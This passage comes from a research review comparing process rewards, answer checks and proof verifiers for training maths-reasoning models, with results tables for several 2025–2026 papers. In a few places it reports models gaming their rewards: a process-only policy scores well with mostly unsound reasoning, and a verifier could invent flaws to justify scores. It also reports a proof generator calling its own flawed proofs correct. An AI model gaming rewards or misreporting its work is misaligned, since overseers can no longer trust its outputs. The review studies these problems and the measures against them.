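| PROGRS | 4 | 74.1% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 50.3% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 35.1% | 22.1% | 59.0% |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 67.8% | 30.8% | 20.2% | 54.0% |
| PROGRS without the steadiness penalty | 8 | 71.8% | 33.5% | 20.2% | 50.5% |

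On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, adding the PRM helped only with centring. Without centring, results were slightly worse than with no PRM. The paper's explanation for why centring works is doubtful. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting the average doesn't change the expected update and only makes it less noisy. That would be true if PROGRS subtracted the same amount from every solution, but it subtracts the average only from wrong solutions. On average, this has the same effect as raising the reward for right ones, so some of the gain may come from a stronger answer reward. A run with a larger answer reward and no PRM could have tested this.

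With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored higher than one of the answer-check runs on MATH500 (81.5% to 77.3%) but lower on AMC23 (57.0% to 66.0%).

Using half as many solutions doesn't mean using half the computation. The PRM in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, several times more than the main policy, and the efficiency comparison doesn't fully count the computation needed to run it. The researchers acknowledge that training can take substantially more computation than with an answer check alone.

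### Rewarding the answer only when the derivation holds

Another way to combine the two signals is to multiply them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and a verifier judged the derivation sound and consistent with that answer, and 0 otherwise. This PRIME is a benchmark for verifiers, unrelated to the training method of the same name.

The verifier gives one verdict on the whole derivation, so a solution can't make up for a wrong answer by collecting rewards for extra steps. The answer check still accounts for most rejections. The verifier rejects lucky guesses, such as a solution that calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, which also gives 4π. Experts who examined models' responses to 2,500 science and mathematics questions found that 17% had a right answer and a flawed derivation.

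The team trained two Qwen3 base models with PPO for 300 steps. Both the baseline and the process-aware runs used gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, but in the baseline it judged only the final answer.

| Policy and reward | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | MATH500 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 4.53% | 20.61% | 17.66% | 40.20% | 17.13% |
| 8B, answer only | 21.04% | 37.18% | 26.91% | 83.20% | 37.12% |
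| 8B, answer and derivation | 29.64% | 45.45% | 31.00% | 86.40% | 41.70% |
| 14B, before training | 7.60% | 32.01% | 23.52% | 57.60% | 24.79% |
| 14B, answer only | 28.85% | 45.17% | 41.26% | 85.00% | 43.15% |
| 14B, answer and derivation | 37.14% | 50.66% | 31.60% | 91.20% | 47.07% |

The smaller policy improved on all seven tests, by 4.6 points on average. Its 8.6-point gain on the AIME is only two to three problems out of 30, but the score is averaged over 16 attempts per problem, so it varies less than a score from a single attempt. The larger policy improved on six tests but lost 9.7 points on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. Its SuperGPQA scores also varied widely when the team trained it with other verifiers, so that test may be especially sensitive to the details of a training run.

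These gains came from an imperfect verifier, gpt-oss-120b, which gave the right verdict on the benchmark's lucky guesses only 46% of the time. This figure understates its ability on ordinary solutions, because Wang and colleagues had kept only cases on which the same model contradicted itself in eight attempts. But the result suggests that a verifier can improve training without catching every lucky guess. It removes the misleading reward from those it catches, and the rest keep the reward they would have earned from the answer check alone. False alarms are a greater danger because they take rewards away from sound solutions.

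Across five verifiers, accuracy on the benchmark predicted how well the trained policies did, with R² above 0.92 for both policy sizes. But five is a small sample, and the better verifiers were also mostly better at matching final answers. The paper compares the verifiers' costs but not the costs of the two kinds of training. Reading a derivation closely probably takes more tokens than comparing two answers, so training that way would use more computation for the same number of steps.

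### Mixing process and outcome rewards in a small model

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) compared process rewards, outcome rewards and mixtures of the two on GSM8K. Each run trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, for 580 steps using GRPO.

Their process reward came from a program rather than a PRM. The program compared the policy's calculations with those in GSM8K's worked solutions, rewarded the share that matched, and subtracted a penalty when a solution had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The outcome reward was an ordinary answer check. The last two columns are based on 45 questions chosen to cover three levels of difficulty.

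| Weight on process / outcome | GSM8K accuracy | Sound reasoning | Average difference in steps from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| 0 / 1 | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.3% | – | – |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.4% | – | – |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 1 / 0 | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |

Process rewards alone gave the highest accuracy, 10 points above the answer check, but the lowest share of sound reasoning, at 22%. The abstract says these solutions have better step validity and are closer in length to the reference, but the paper's measurements contradict this. Adding a 10% answer reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and raised the share of sound reasoning to 60%.

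The accuracy result is weak evidence for PRMs. A program that has every intermediate number in a worked solution makes fewer mistakes than a learned scorer, and few training problems come with such solutions. "Process only" also includes outcome information, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer. The comparison mainly shows that a small policy learns faster when it gets credit for partly correct solutions, which an answer check doesn't give.

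Palandye and colleagues suggest that conflicting signals explain why the mixture with 10% process reward did worse than the answer check alone. They trained each model only once, though, so the 4.5-point difference could also be chance. The step check takes almost no compute to run, but the process-only policy writes longer solutions, and comparing the models at an equal number of training steps doesn't account for the extra length.

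### Grading proofs without a final answer

None of these combinations works for a proof, because a proof has no final answer to compare. If the proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker can replace the answer check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof checker's acceptance among the rewards that don't require a human to judge each attempt. For proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, the reward has to come from a person or, increasingly, another language model that reads the proof.

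*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), published ten months after DeepSeek rejected learned rewards for reasoning, describes a generative verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or gaps, and 0 if there is a fatal flaw. The team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and paid mathematical experts to score a sample. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

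A verifier could still earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaw that justified the score. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the problems in a review really exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's reviews, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

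The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof generator. Before this training, a generator that wrote and assessed a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The team therefore made it append a review of its own work and rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score) · (quality of its review)

The whole reward is 0 if the format is wrong. With a review of full quality, the formula gives these rewards:

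| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always earns a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for hiding it, and a higher one still for fixing it. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so the generator gets the full reward if both models miss the same flaw.

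As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier reviews each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every reported problem by majority vote. A proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed reviews support, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported problems. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labels.

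The second check is necessary because repeated reviews raise more false alarms as well as catching more flaws. If a single review catches a flaw 10% of the time, the chance that 64 independent reviews all miss it is 0.1%. But if each review has a 5% chance of flagging a sound proof, at least one of the 64 will flag it 96% of the time. Repetition also helps much less with flaws the verifier rarely detects. At a 1% detection rate, all 64 reviews miss the flaw more than half the time.

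For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used the same model to write and review proofs. The model started with 64 proofs per problem and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 reviews. Human experts marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

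These marks are stronger evidence than the team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of its own problems, because the verifier that judged that comparison had also been used to train DeepSeek's generator. Neither test shows how much the verifier's rewards contributed, because the team doesn't report a run that used the same amount of computation with a different reward.

Verifiers still have trouble with more advanced proofs. On *AdvancedMathBench*, gpt-oss-120b accepted nearly every valid proof but missed the real flaw in most invalid ones. Used as a reward model, such a verifier would seldom discourage valid proofs but could give many invalid ones full marks.
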